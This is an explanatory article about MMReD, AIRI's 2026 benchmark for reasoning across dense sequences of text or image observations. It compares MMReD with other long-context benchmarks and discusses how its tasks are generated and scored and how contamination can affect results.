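# MMReD: AIRI's benchmark for reasoning across a whole long context

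## What MMReD is and who made it

MMReD (Multi-Modal Reasoning in Dense Context) is a benchmark for AI models, a set of questions with known answers that researchers put to many models under the same conditions to compare their scores. Each question comes with a sequence of observations, the successive states of a small invented world, and the model has to work out the answer from them. A group at AIRI, an AI research institute in Moscow, built the benchmark and presented it in April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences.

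MMReD has 24 tasks, and its longest sequences have 128 observations, which the model receives as either text or images. Some tasks only require the model to find one fact. Others depend on many or all of the observations, and the "dense context" in the benchmark's name refers to this kind of input, which has little or no filler. The AI Alliance (2026), a Russian organisation of technology companies and researchers that has since adopted the benchmark, gives the example of characters who move between rooms, with a record of where everyone is at each step. If the question were who spent the most steps in the kitchen, no single step would be enough to answer it, and a model that skipped a stretch in the middle could easily name the wrong person.

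In *MMReD*, Kurkin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested lost accuracy as the number of observations grew. These included general-purpose models, models specialised for code and "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On certain tasks, even the leading reasoning models got nothing right at 128 observations. Kurkin and colleagues take this as a sign of an inherent limitation in current model architectures. The decline alone doesn't establish that, since a model can also do badly because of its training.

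### The authors, the institute and the dates

The ICLR paper has five authors: Maxim Kurkin, Boris Shirokikh, Irina Abdullaeva, Viktoriia Chekalina and Andrey Kuznetsov. The first four had already described the benchmark at the Lomonosov conference, a yearly meeting at Moscow State University for students and young scientists. Their two-page summary, also titled *MMReD* (Kurkin, Shirokikh and colleagues, 2024), lists Kuznetsov as their scientific supervisor and AIRI as their institution.

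The year in the summary's page header, 2024, is almost certainly wrong. The conference keeps the file in its 2025 archive, and the text includes results for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. The header was presumably left over from the previous year's template.

AIRI describes its mission as creating "universal artificial intelligence systems that solve real-world problems", and its researchers publish on subjects ranging from recommender systems to the wetting of quartz in oil reservoirs. Some of them have worked on long inputs for several years. An article on AIRI's blog describes a form of recurrent memory that removes limits on the length of the sequences a model can process. In 2024 AIRI researchers and colleagues in Moscow and London released BABILong, a test of reasoning over very long documents. The institute also builds models, including a small one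 for agent tasks that it introduced in November 2026, according to CNews' *AIRI представил экономичную текстовую модель для агентных задач* (2026).

By the time of the Lomonosov summary, Kurkin and colleagues already had much of MMReD's design, including text and image inputs, sequences of up to 128 steps (called frames), and a split between tasks about one frame and tasks about the whole sequence. They named document analysis and video understanding as intended uses. The abstract of the ICLR paper adds that there are 24 tasks and reports a new attempt to fix the weakness by training models further. The usual training methods did not generalize well to longer sequences.

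The authors also changed their diagnosis. In the summary, they concluded that current pretraining methods are insufficient for long-context tasks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. In the later ICLR paper, they blamed the architecture, the design of the network itself. The two explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. Developers can fix a training problem by changing the data or the objective, while an architectural limit would require a different kind of network.

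The AIRI group presented *MMReD* as a poster at ICLR 2026, which ran from 23 to 27 April in Rio de Janeiro (Mila, 2026). The models it tested must be older than the conference, and the strongest public models as of December 2026 are newer than all of them. The finding that every tested model declined is therefore not direct evidence about the newest systems.

On 24 July 2026 the AI Alliance included MMReD in a public leaderboard for reasoning in Russian. The leaderboard belongs to MERA, which the Alliance describes on its *Find a benchmark* page as an independent, reproducible framework for evaluating models on Russian-language tasks. The leaderboard is called MERA TEXT in the July announcement and MERA Reason in the Alliance's list of news. MERA Text 2.0, an update with 12 new private tests, launched on 1 September 2026.

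The July leaderboard includes MMReD and three sets of hard mathematics problems: Luzitania, with 251 advanced problems, many from olympiads; TMath, with 310 from Russian and Moscow olympiads; and ruAIME, with 724 from an American competition, translated into Russian. The problems in these three sets mostly call for a mathematical idea, and the AI Alliance notes that the ruAIME statements are usually short. MMReD uses only basic arithmetic, and its difficulty lies in keeping track of dozens of states.

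The MERA release also lets outsiders run the tasks. The Alliance links to a code repository, with instructions for running evaluations and submitting results, and to the leaderboard, where users can compare models on each problem set separately. The MERA version has sequences of 32, 64 or 128 states and tests text models, so it leaves out the image half of MMReD. The abstract of the ICLR paper mentions no code, data or licence.

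### What a model takes in

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that reads and writes text. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a number. The network turns the numbers into vectors, passes information between them over many layers, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

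The context window is the most input, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at once. In English, 100 tokens make roughly 75 words, so a window of 128,000 tokens can hold a full-length novel. MMReD's figure of 128 counts observations, not thousands of tokens, and each observation is many tokens long. If a text observation took 100 tokens, the longest sequence would be 12,800 tokens, a tenth of that window, so a model could fail on it with most of the window still empty.

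A large vision-language model (LVLM) is an LLM that also accepts images. Usually, an image encoder divides a picture into small patches and computes vectors from them, and an adapter converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for text. The model then processes them as tokens in the same sequence as the text. Images fill the context window faster than words do, because a single image can take hundreds of tokens where a sentence describing it takes twenty. *MMLongBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes vision-language models that handle hundreds of images, mixed with text, in one pass. Models of that class can therefore accept 128 images as input, though they may not interpret them correctly.

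Reasoning models are LLMs or LVLMs trained to write out intermediate steps before the answer. On a counting question, a standard model that answers straight away has to do all its counting inside the layers of the network, whereas a reasoning model can go through the observations one by one, write down a running tally and read it back. This should help on MMReD, and in the Lomonosov summary Kurkin and colleagues found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat standard ones.

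MMReD scores answers by exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's final answer equals the reference answer. There is no partial credit, so an answer of 41 when the correct count is 42 scores the same as no answer.

Under that rule, small slips can greatly reduce accuracy on a long sequence. Suppose a model reads each observation correctly with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and any error makes the answer wrong. It then answers correctly with probability *p*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of observations. With *p* = 0.99, accuracy is about 72% at 32 observations, 53% at 64 and 28% at 128. These numbers don't predict results on MMReD, because real errors are probably not independent and many answers would still be right after one error (a miscount by a single step rarely changes who was in the kitchen most often). They do show that accuracy can fall steeply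 as the sequence grows, even if the model reads each observation just as well.

### Why accepting a long input is not the same as using it

The context window limits only how much input a model can accept. A developer can extend it by changing how the network encodes each token's position and then training the model for a while on longer texts. The model can then take a long document without an error and write a fluent reply, but this procedure doesn't guarantee that the reply draws on the whole document.

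Part of the difficulty comes from how the network moves information around. Most LLMs are transformers, a type of network in which each token collects information from earlier tokens through an operation called attention. The network gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If a single passage holds the answer, nearly all the weight can go to that passage. But if the answer depends equally on 128 observations, each gets less than 1% of the weight on average and contributes only faintly to the result. A transformer performs many of these operations in parallel and repeats them over many layers, so it has ways around the problem, but it has to learn them. Ordinary training may do little to teach them, because the last few sentences are often enough to predict the next word of a typical text.

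Tests on earlier models support this. The Decoder's *AI language models struggle to connect the dots in long texts* covers NoLiMa, a benchmark from researchers at LMU Munich, the Munich Center for Machine Learning and Adobe Research. They tested 12 models that could each accept at least 128,000 tokens, using questions that shared no vocabulary with the relevant passage. In an invented example, a model might read that a woman has an apartment beside the Eiffel Tower and be asked who lives in Paris. It can't answer by looking for a matching word. The Decoder reports that at 32,000 tokens, at most a quarter of what each model could accept, most had lost half of the capability they showed on short texts. Reasoning models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1, scored below 50% on the longer inputs.

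Those models are all old, and their scores are no guide to what current ones can do. The difference between accepting a long input and using it still applies, because a context window's size, however large, measures only how much text a model can accept.

AIRI's earlier *BABILong* similarly argued that input sizes had grown dramatically while testing methods had not kept up. It scattered the facts needed for 20 kinds of reasoning task through long natural text, much of it fiction. Popular models used about 20% of the context length, according to www1.ru's *The development was reported by the press service of the AIRI Institute* (2024), and they did worse as the tasks became harder and the texts longer.

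The standard test at the time was needle-in-a-haystack, in which a model has to find a small piece of information in a very long text. In its account of BABILong, AIRI objected that the test had become so common that many developers put similar tasks into their training data, which made the scores less objective. A model trained on such tasks may do very well on them without having practised anything else a long document might require.

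## How using a whole context differs from finding one fact

A museum's visitor log might have one line for each of 128 days. A reader needs only one line to find out how many people came on 3 May. To check whether more people came on the day of a storm than on the day a new wing opened, the reader has to locate two lines and compare them. But the reader needs every line to work out which weekday was busiest overall, because skipping a week or two could change the answer.

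The three questions use the same input, but one requires finding a single part, another combining a few selected parts, and the third weighing every part. MMReD covers this whole range. In the ICLR abstract, Kurkin and colleagues describe tasks that run from passkey retrieval (finding one planted item) to those requiring "selective or uniform attention to all context chunks". Whether a context is dense depends on the question as well as the input, so the museum log is dense for the weekday question but sparse for the one about 3 May.

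### Density, length and reasoning steps

Researchers used to sort long-input tests mainly by length. In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) objected that this grouped tasks with little in common, such as summarizing a book and finding one figure in a financial report. They proposed also considering scope, the amount of information a task requires, and dispersion, the difficulty of finding it. In their example of the Wikipedia article on New York City, looking up the population requires one snippet, so scope and dispersion are both low. Counting the article's syllables requires all of the text but no searching, so only scope is high. Explaining why the city is prominent on the world stage is high in both.

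Goldman and colleagues surveyed existing tests and found few that were high in both scope and dispersion. The ones with the largest scope were artificial and low in dispersion. MMReD's whole-sequence tasks arguably also have large scope and low dispersion, since every state matters and all of them come in the same plain format.

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turned these ideas into formulas. Let *L* be the length of the input in tokens, *S* the number of tokens that hold evidence for the answer, and *H* the distance from the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then:

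- scope = *S* / *L*
- dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

Scope here means the share of the input that is relevant, or its density, whereas Goldman and colleagues meant an absolute amount. Suppose a 10,000-token document has two relevant passages of 50 tokens each. The scope is 1% wherever the passages are, but dispersion is 0 if they are side by side and 1 if they are at opposite ends. In a fully dense context, *H*, *S* and *L* are all equal, so the second formula becomes zero divided by zero. Dispersion is undefined in that case because there is no filler for the evidence to be scattered in.

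Their third property is reasoning depth, the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the result of the one before. To say which of two films came out first, a model looks up two dates and compares them. The lookups don't depend on each other, so the depth is two, and it would still be two with ten films. Length, density and depth can all vary separately:

| What the question is about | Length | Density | Depth |
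|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a dog that appears in one line of a 300-page novel | Long | Near zero | 1 |
| The total of a table with 12 rows and 5 columns | Short | Full | 2 |
| A deadline in a long contract, where clause 4 refers to clause 31 and clause 31 to an annex | Long | Near zero | 3 |
| The busiest weekday in the museum log | Medium | Full | 3 |

Some questions don't fit this scheme neatly. The density of a question such as "Was the museum ever closed?" depends on its answer, which isn't known in advance. One line of the log is enough to show that the museum was closed, but it takes the whole log to show that it never was. Depth also depends on how operations are counted. By the convention of Qin and colleagues, adding up the table's 60 cells can count as a single operation, but a person or model that keeps a running total performs 59 additions, each of which depends on the last.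 A dense task can therefore be classed as shallow and still involve a lot of sequential work.

How fast the work grows with input length also matters. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) sorts benchmarks by whether the processing they require stays roughly constant, grows in proportion to the input's length, or grows with its square. The 3 May question depends on one line, however long the log is. The work for the weekday question doubles when the number of days doubles. A question that required comparing every pair of days would take 8,128 comparisons for 128 days and about four times as many for 256.

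To see whether these properties affect real models, Qin and colleagues built LURCH, a set of 6,550 questions about natural English texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They tested four models on it, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and estimated how scores varied with each property when the others stayed the same. Within a task, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of a property was associated with a score drop of 2.1 percentage points for scope, 1.7 for length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. The drop for length was about twice as large when scope was high (1.6 points) as when it was low (0.75).

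These results from natural documents support the idea behind MMReD, but only weakly. The effects are small, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash a larger scope went with slightly higher scores. More importantly, the evidence for the median LURCH question makes up only 0.66% of the text. The study mostly compares very sparse inputs with slightly less sparse ones, so applying its results to inputs where everything matters is a big extrapolation.

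### The needle test

In one widely used version of the needle-in-a-haystack test, testers hide a sentence containing a "magic number" among essays by the investor Paul Graham and ask the model for the number. They vary the length of the text and the position of the sentence, then plot the scores as a grid of coloured squares. New models often scored well at every length and position, which made the whole grid green. *BABILong* criticises the original default setup, which used the same needle at every position and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 10.

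A green grid on the needle test means that the model can find a sentence that looks out of place, which it may be able to do without using the surrounding essays. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the test can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. At 128,000 tokens, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B found the needle every time but scored 2.9 out of 100 on writing answers with citations and 14.0 on ranking passages by relevance. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle only 36% of the time but scored 43.6 and 59.7 on those two tasks.

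### bAbI's toy stories and BABILong

Some older tests used stories simple enough for a program to write. bAbI, which Jason Weston and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2016, has 20 tasks based on a simulation in which characters move around and handle objects. Each event becomes a short sentence, such as "Mary traveled to the office", and a question might be "Where is Mary?" Other tasks involve counting, making lists, deduction or finding a path. Because the program tracks the state of the simulated world, it can produce any number of new stories with correct answers. In their Lomonosov summary, Kurkin and colleagues name bAbI as the inspiration for MMReD.

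bAbI stories are short by current standards. BABILong uses the same stories, with their sentences in the original order but scattered through a book. In principle the result can be of any length, and the ready-made versions go up to 10 million tokens.

The first three tasks need one, two and three facts respectively, and a second fact can be harder to find than the first. One example in *BABILong* asks where the milk is, and the answer depends on two sentences, "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway". The second sentence doesn't mention milk, so a search for sentences resembling the question is likely to miss it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a text for relevant passages and gives the model only those, had this problem. It reached about 60% accuracy on one-fact questions at any text length, but did worse than random guessing on questions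 that needed two or three facts.

BABILong is best known for reporting that popular models used only 10–20% of their context. That figure is based on how long the input could get before accuracy fell below 85%, and it doesn't mean that the models ignored the rest of the text. On one-fact questions, GPT-4 stayed above 85% up to 16,000 tokens, an eighth of its 128,000-token window. Most models managed only 4,000 tokens, and the range on this task was from 5% to 50% of the window. With two facts hidden in book text, every model was below 85%. The researchers note that 85% isn't a universal standard, and a lower threshold would have given a higher figure. Some small recurrent models did far better after training on the tasks. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

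### What changes when the filler is removed

*BABILong* includes a baseline that gives models the stories without any book text. In this baseline, the median model answered 99% of one-fact questions correctly, but only 64% of two-fact questions, 38% of three-fact questions and 28% of counting questions. Of the 34 models tested, 11 scored below 85% on all of the first three tasks. A good part of the models' difficulty at longer lengths therefore came from the stories themselves.

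Even so, a bare bAbI story isn't a dense context. Stories for the three-fact task have 4 to 320 facts, only three of which are relevant. Counting stories have up to 52 facts, of which one to ten are relevant. The rest are distractors of the same kind, about other people and objects. Removing the book text greatly raises the density, but getting close to 100% also requires different questions, like those in MMReD's whole-sequence tasks.

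In a dense context, a model also can't rely on the style of a sentence to tell whether it matters. A line about Mary and the milk may look odd in the middle of an old novel, and *BABILong* acknowledges that models trained on its tasks can learn to spot the small bAbI vocabulary. The effect may be modest, at least for models without that training. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of filler at lengths up to 12,000 tokens and found average accuracy of 75% with random noise, 74% with natural text and 72% with synthetic text resembling the story.

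When every sentence in the context matters, a search tool also can't safely shorten the input. If only three sentences out of 10,000 mattered, a good search tool could reduce the input to those three.

Leaving out filler also makes the results harder to interpret. A researcher can add 100,000 tokens of filler without changing the underlying problem, so any drop in accuracy comes from the extra text. But when every added observation has to be taken into account, a drop between 32 and 128 observations reflects both the longer input and the bigger problem.

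### MLRBench and MMLongBench

Hengle and colleagues extended BABILong's design to other languages with MLRBench, which has seven bAbI tasks in parallel versions in English, German, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese. Context lengths range from the story alone to 128,000 tokens. They group the tasks into retrieval, multi-hop inference (chaining facts), aggregation, and uncertainty, where the model should recognize that the story doesn't settle the answer.

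Most of the experiments used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. With step-by-step prompting, its average accuracy across the seven languages fell from 60% on bare stories to 25% at 128,000 tokens. In English, between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 76% to 42% on simple factual questions and from 30% to 8% on chains of facts. In these stories, overall accuracy was slightly higher on aggregation, which requires gathering many facts, than on chaining, which requires linking a few in the right order.

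Hengle and colleagues conclude that the model used less than 30% of its claimed context. This figure isn't directly comparable with BABILong's 10–20%, because the two benchmarks define usable context differently. MLRBench counts a length as usable if accuracy stays within 30% of the best score on stories without filler, which puts the threshold at about 42%. By BABILong's threshold of 85%, the same model would have had no usable context, since it scored only 60% without filler. Both benchmarks did find a trend in the same direction.

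MMLongBench, from Wang and colleagues, has 13,331 examples and, unlike MMReD, no toy world. The examples fall into five categories: answering questions about pictured things with the help of Wikipedia passages, needle tasks with images, learning to classify pictures from hundreds of examples, summarizing documents, and answering questions about long documents. Each example comes in five lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, counting image patches and words together. Wang and colleagues tested 46 vision-language models and found plenty of room for improvement in both open and closed ones. They also found that models with stronger reasoning tended to do better on long inputs.

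Much of MMLongBench is sparse. In the Wikipedia questions and the needle tasks, and often in the document questions, the extra length consists of distractors. Summarization comes closest to a dense task, but a good summary can leave out many details. MMReD includes questions with one exact answer that depends on the whole sequence, which MMLongBench mostly lacks.

### Do toy worlds predict anything about real documents?

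The obvious objection to bAbI-style tests is that nobody needs a model to do the tasks in them, such as tracking where Mary takes the milk. The vocabulary is tiny, the sentences follow a few patterns, and nothing is ambiguous. Hengle and colleagues say that they don't claim their scores correlate with all forms of real-world long-context reasoning.

Yen and colleagues tested the objection most directly. They evaluated 59 models on seven categories of task and, for 35 of the models, compared the ranking on synthetic tests with the ranking on realistic ones. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. No synthetic task's correlation averaged more than 0.8 across the realistic categories. The original needle test correlated poorly with the realistic tests, as did the average score on RULER, a popular suite that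 adds harder needles and some synthetic aggregation. Question answering over retrieved passages, where even the irrelevant passages are on a related topic, predicted the realistic rankings better.

Part of the explanation is that the needle test was too easy. Most models scored close to 100% or close to zero, so it couldn't separate them. Harder synthetic tasks, with decoy needles placed around the real one, spread the models out and predicted realistic performance better. Yen and colleagues kept some of these tasks in HELMET as a useful sanity check. Their result counts against easy retrieval tests much more than against artificial data in general. MMReD may have the opposite problem, because a task on which the leading models all score 0% can't predict how their performance will differ elsewhere.

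Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that, for images, performance on a single task is a weak proxy for overall long-context ability. At 128,000 tokens, two models they tested, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, were almost level on the needle tasks, with 42.4 and 41.6. On learning from examples, InternVL3-8B scored 8.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 41.2, but on summarization InternVL3-8B led by 40.8 to 25.2.

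But this finding is also a problem for realistic tests. In HELMET, writing with citations and learning from examples correlated poorly with most of the other categories, although both are much closer to real use than a needle test is. Rankings also shift somewhat between the synthetic and more realistic parts of *Oolong* (2025), an aggregation benchmark. If results on one realistic task don't predict results on another, it is a bit unfair to criticize only toy stories for the same failing.

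Defenders of synthetic tests also argue, with good reason, that only controlled data allows length to vary while everything else stays fixed. Without that control, longer inputs can appear easier. On MMLongBench, the average score of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 73.5 at 8,000 tokens to 77.2 at 128,000, mostly because its summarization score doubled from 32.0 to 65.3. MMLongBench shortens documents by cutting off the end, so a model with a longer input has more of the text it is supposed to summarize. On the needle tasks, the same model's score fell from 84.7 to 73.4.

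Qin and colleagues recognize this problem in their own study of natural texts and suggest that future work vary the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed, as BABILong and MLRBench already do. MMReD can do the same for questions about a single observation. This control is weaker for its whole-sequence tasks, because a longer sequence also contains more evidence. The designers can fix the vocabulary, the rules of the world and the type of question, but not the amount of work needed to answer it.

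It is also hard to say whether a toy test would overstate or understate how well a model handles real material. Real documents are messier than bAbI stories, so a model that handles the stories could still fail on a contract. But real documents often repeat their important points, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a model can miss a lot and still answer correctly. An exact count over a sequence with no repetition may be harder than most of what people want from a model. It is closer to auditing a ledger or counting events in security footage than to summarizing a report.

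Neither HELMET nor MMLongBench includes MMReD, so their correlations don't show how well MMReD predicts performance in real use. Testing this directly would require running a few dozen models on MMReD and on realistic dense tasks, such as audits or event counts, and comparing the rankings.

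## How the tasks are built and scored

A computer program produces MMReD's sequences, questions and answers, and the AI Alliance describes the data as fully synthetic. The program records where everyone is at each step and uses that record to generate the questions and compute the answers.

### From an invented world to a question

A generator of this kind starts by fixing the characters, the rooms and the number of steps. It then chooses a room for every character at every step, either at random or by some rule of movement, and stores the choices in a table. Here is an invented illustration, much shorter than MMReD's longest sequences:

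| Step | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kitchen | Study |
| 2 | Kitchen | Garden |
| 3 | Study | Garden |
| 4 | Study | Study |
| 5 | Garden | Study |
| 6 | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| 7 | Kitchen | Study |
| 8 | Garden | Study |

Each row becomes one observation. As text, step 5 might read "Anna is in the garden. Boris is in the study." As an image, it might be a floor plan with one figure in each of those rooms. The model receives the eight observations in order, but not the table.

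bAbI's stories report only events, so the reader has to infer where everyone is in between. In that style, Anna's eight steps would shrink to five sentences: she starts in the kitchen, then goes to the study, the garden, the kitchen and the garden. A reader who missed her move to the study would place her wrongly at both step 3 and step 4. MMReD's characters have a recorded location at every step, so misreading one observation affects only that step. This format also suits images, because it is easier to draw where people are than to draw that someone has just left.

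A generator usually makes questions from templates such as "Where was ___ at step ___?" It fills the gaps with a name and a number, then looks up the answer in the table, or counts rows if the question is about a total. Text and image versions of the same sequence therefore share one answer. The generator can also label 128 steps as reliably as eight, whereas a person counting by hand would make mistakes at that length.

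The questions still have to be well posed. In the illustration, Anna spends four steps in the kitchen and two each in the study and the garden, so "Which room did Anna use least?" has two correct answers. The program should detect the tie and discard the question. "How many times was Anna in the kitchen?" is worse, because it could mean four steps or two visits. The program would calculate one of these numbers and mark down every model that gave the other. A bad template can spoil an entire task this way, while careless human annotators spoil only a few answers.

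### The 24 tasks

The ICLR abstract suggests three rough groups of tasks, divided by how much of the sequence the model must attend to. The sample questions below are invented and use the table above.

- **Passkey retrieval:** Where was Anna at step 5? She was in the garden, and the other seven observations don't matter.
- **Selective attention:** Where was Boris when Anna first entered the garden? The model has to check Anna's location from the start until it reaches step 5, then look up Boris, who was in the study.
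- **Uniform attention:** Where did Boris spend the most steps? He was in the study for five of the eight. For how many steps were Anna and Boris together? They were together for two, steps 4 and 6. Every observation counts equally towards these answers.

In the earlier Lomonosov summary, Kurkin and colleagues divided the tasks into only two types. "Scene-referenced" tasks, also labelled NIAH (needle-in-a-haystack), require information from specific frames, while "long-context" tasks require reasoning over the entire sequence. The question about Anna at step 5 is clearly scene-referenced, and the two in the uniform group are clearly long-context.

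The question about Anna's first visit to the garden is harder to classify. Its answer is in a single frame, but the model has to go through part of the sequence to find that frame. Counting such questions as scene-referenced tasks would probably lower the average for that group, which matters when comparing scores.

The AI Alliance goes further than the abstract, saying that every part of the input in MMReD is relevant. That can't be true of passkey retrieval. The Russian version may have kept only the whole-sequence tasks, or the announcement may describe only the part of MMReD that sets it apart from other tests.

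RULER, the synthetic suite that did poorly in Yen and colleagues' comparison, has a similar range. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) group its 13 tasks into retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. Their own leaderboard at Stanford uses two RULER question-answering tasks but omits the aggregation tasks, which are the closest to MMReD's whole-sequence questions. A model's high place on a long-context leaderboard may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do on those questions.

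An overall average can also be misleading because the 24 tasks differ so much. A model that scored 100% on 12 tasks and 0% on the other 12 would average 50%, the same as a model that scored 50% on every task. The group scores would show the difference.

### How much error a question tolerates

Suppose a model misreads one entry in the illustration and puts Boris in the study at step 6 instead of the kitchen. It would find Anna and Boris together only once, so its answer to that question would be wrong. The other two answers would still be correct. Anna is in the garden at step 5 as before, and Boris's total for the study rises from five to six, so it remains his highest.

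The table has 16 entries, and a reader could mistake each for either of two other rooms, which gives 32 possible single misreadings. They affect the questions very unequally:

| Question | Correct answer | Single misreadings that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Anna at step 5? | Garden | 2 of 32 |
| Where did Boris spend the most steps? | Study | 0 of 32 |
| For how many steps were they together? | 2 | 20 of 32 |

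The question about Boris depends on the whole sequence, but it would take at least two misreadings to change the answer. The Alliance correctly warns that one mishandled step "may" lead to a wrong answer, but the risk depends heavily on the question.

The differences grow with length. Suppose each character is equally likely to be in any of the three rooms at each step, and a model misreads 1% of locations at random but otherwise reasons perfectly. Its accuracy on questions like the one about Anna would be 99% at any length. On the question about time together, it would be about 68% at 32 steps, 51% at 64 and 34% at 128. On the question about the most-used room, it would stay above 90% at all three lengths, because random misreadings partly cancel out and the gap between the top two rooms tends to grow with length.

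The same small weakness can therefore cause a steep decline on one whole-sequence task and almost none on another. Real models also make systematic errors, such as consistently undercounting or losing track after a certain point, and these would lower scores more than random errors would.

### What exact-match scoring leaves out

Exact-match scoring is objective, takes little compute, and needs no second model as a judge. But the testers have to decide in advance what counts as the same answer, for example whether "two" matches "2" or "the study" matches "study".

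In Russian, the natural answer to "Where was Anna?" is "в саду" ("in the garden"), but the reference answer might be the dictionary form, "сад". A strict comparison would mark the reply wrong. Clear prompt instructions and cleaning up the output before comparison usually prevent this, though a model that doesn't follow the format can still lose points for correct answers.

A correct final answer can also hide faulty reasoning. *MMReason* (2025), a benchmark for problems that combine images and text, scores the intermediate steps as well as the final answer because models can guess the answer or recall it from leaked test data. In the illustration, a model could miss that Anna and Boris are together at step 4, wrongly put them together at step 5, and still reach the correct total of two.

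Guessing is more likely to succeed on some questions than on others. With three rooms, a random guess about a room is right a third of the time, however long the sequence. For the number of steps spent together, the best guess without the observations is the most likely total. Under the same random rule of movement, that guess would be right about 27% of the time at eight steps, 15% at 32 and 7% at 128. Accuracy on counting tasks would therefore fall with length even if a model only guessed this way, which may explain some of the decline on those tasks.

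This also helps in interpreting the 0% scores that Kurkin and colleagues found for leading reasoning models on certain tasks. A model that named a room at random would usually score higher. Those tasks probably have many possible answers, as counting does, or the models made the same kind of mistake every time. The models may also have run out of space for their reasoning before giving a usable answer. Only their written output could show which explanation applies.

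The Alliance lists "basic calculations without external tools" among the abilities that MMReD evaluates. A model that could run code would need only a few lines to answer every question about Anna and Boris, once it had copied the observations into a table. A low score on MMReD is therefore weak evidence of how well a coding agent would handle the same text. With images, the agent would also have to recognise the contents of each one before it could count anything.

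### Why the same world comes as text and as images

A model given the sentence "Anna is in the garden" doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. If it answers correctly from text but fails on images of the same sequence, it can do the reasoning and is probably misreading the images. A developer could then try a better image encoder or better training on images. Those changes alone wouldn't be enough for a model that also fails on the text, for example because it can't count.

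News coverage of another benchmark, Humanity's Sixth Sense, draws the same distinction. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал*, reports that the best multimodal model scored 53.6%, against 93.1% for humans, and that failures of vision caused 94% of the errors, while failures of logic caused few. A paired design like MMReD's can give a rough split of this kind without anyone diagnosing each error.

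*ReadBench* (2025), another benchmark, applied the idea to ordinary reading. It turned the passages in existing text-only tests into images but left the instructions and questions as text. *ReadBench* reports that leading models lost only a little accuracy on short inputs but much more on long ones with several pages. Text resolution made almost no difference.

The gap between text and image scores could widen with length even if models read each image as accurately in long inputs as in short ones, because a constant error rate compounds over more observations. If a model read 99.9% of text observations and 99% of images correctly, and any error spoiled the answer, the gap would grow from 7 points at eight observations (99% against 92%) to 60 points at 128 (88% against 28%).

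Each retrieval question in MMReD is about one image and tests whether the model can find that image in the sequence and read it, with hardly any further reasoning. If a model fails these questions, its low scores on the whole-sequence tasks may have little to do with aggregation. Because the program can identify the frame that holds the answer, researchers can also test whether that frame's position matters, as Kurkin and colleagues did in the Lomonosov summary.

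But a high retrieval score doesn't rule out errors in reading the images. As the calculation above shows, a model that reads 99% of images correctly could still get most answers wrong at 128 steps from misreadings alone. To keep such errors to at most 10% of answers, it would have to read about 99.92% of images correctly. On 100 retrieval questions, a model with 99% accuracy makes one error on average and one with 99.92% accuracy usually makes none, so it would take many more questions to tell them apart.

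Text and image scores are also hard to compare fairly because images take so many more tokens. *CoMemo* (2025), which proposes a new design for vision-language models, reports roughly 2,000 tokens per image at a high-resolution setting. At that rate, 128 images would take 256,000 tokens, 20 times the earlier estimate of 12,800 for a text sequence of the same length. A model could then score lower on the images because the input is longer, even if it recognised everything in them.

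Developers can compress images so that they use fewer tokens. One design that *CoMemo* uses for comparison halves the average input this way, for example from 32,000 tokens to 16,000. But compression can also discard the small details that show who is in which room, and the task would then become a test of vision rather than of long context. Researchers could instead pad the text with filler until the text and image versions had the same number of tokens, but then the text would no longer be a dense context.

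The inference fails more obviously when the two scores come from different models. DeepSeek-R1 accepts only text, so if it scores higher on text than a vision-language model does on images, it may just be better at reasoning. A fair test gives the text and image versions to the same vision-language model, with the same instructions and the same allowance for written reasoning.

The text and image versions also have to carry the same information. If the text numbers each step but the images don't, the model has to count images to find step 5. If the text names Anna but the image shows only a figure in a red coat, the model has to remember who wears red. Either difference would lower the image score even if the model saw the rooms correctly.

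Some errors don't fit the division. A model might describe every image correctly when asked about it alone, and count correctly from text, but fail to count from the images. It would then score high on text and low on images, just as if it had misread the images. Asking it to transcribe the images before answering would help separate the two cases.

### Fresh questions and the risk of training on them

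Test questions lose their value if they were in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. The Alliance says that procedural generation keeps MMReD's tasks out of training data. This is true of questions that testers generate afresh and keep private. Even the small example with Anna and Boris has nine possible arrangements at each step, which gives about 43 million possible eight-step sequences and about 10¹²² possible 128-step sequences. A new random sequence of 128 steps will practically never match an old one.

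Short sequences offer much less protection, since the same world has only 81 possible sequences of two steps. Once testers publish a fixed set of questions, it can also end up in training data. A dataset named "mmred" on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, has between 10,000 and 100,000 rows of text and includes training files for sequences of two and eight steps. An anonymous account uploaded it on 15 May 2025, almost a year before ICLR. The account's link to the AIRI group is uncertain, although researchers often share files anonymously while a paper is under review.

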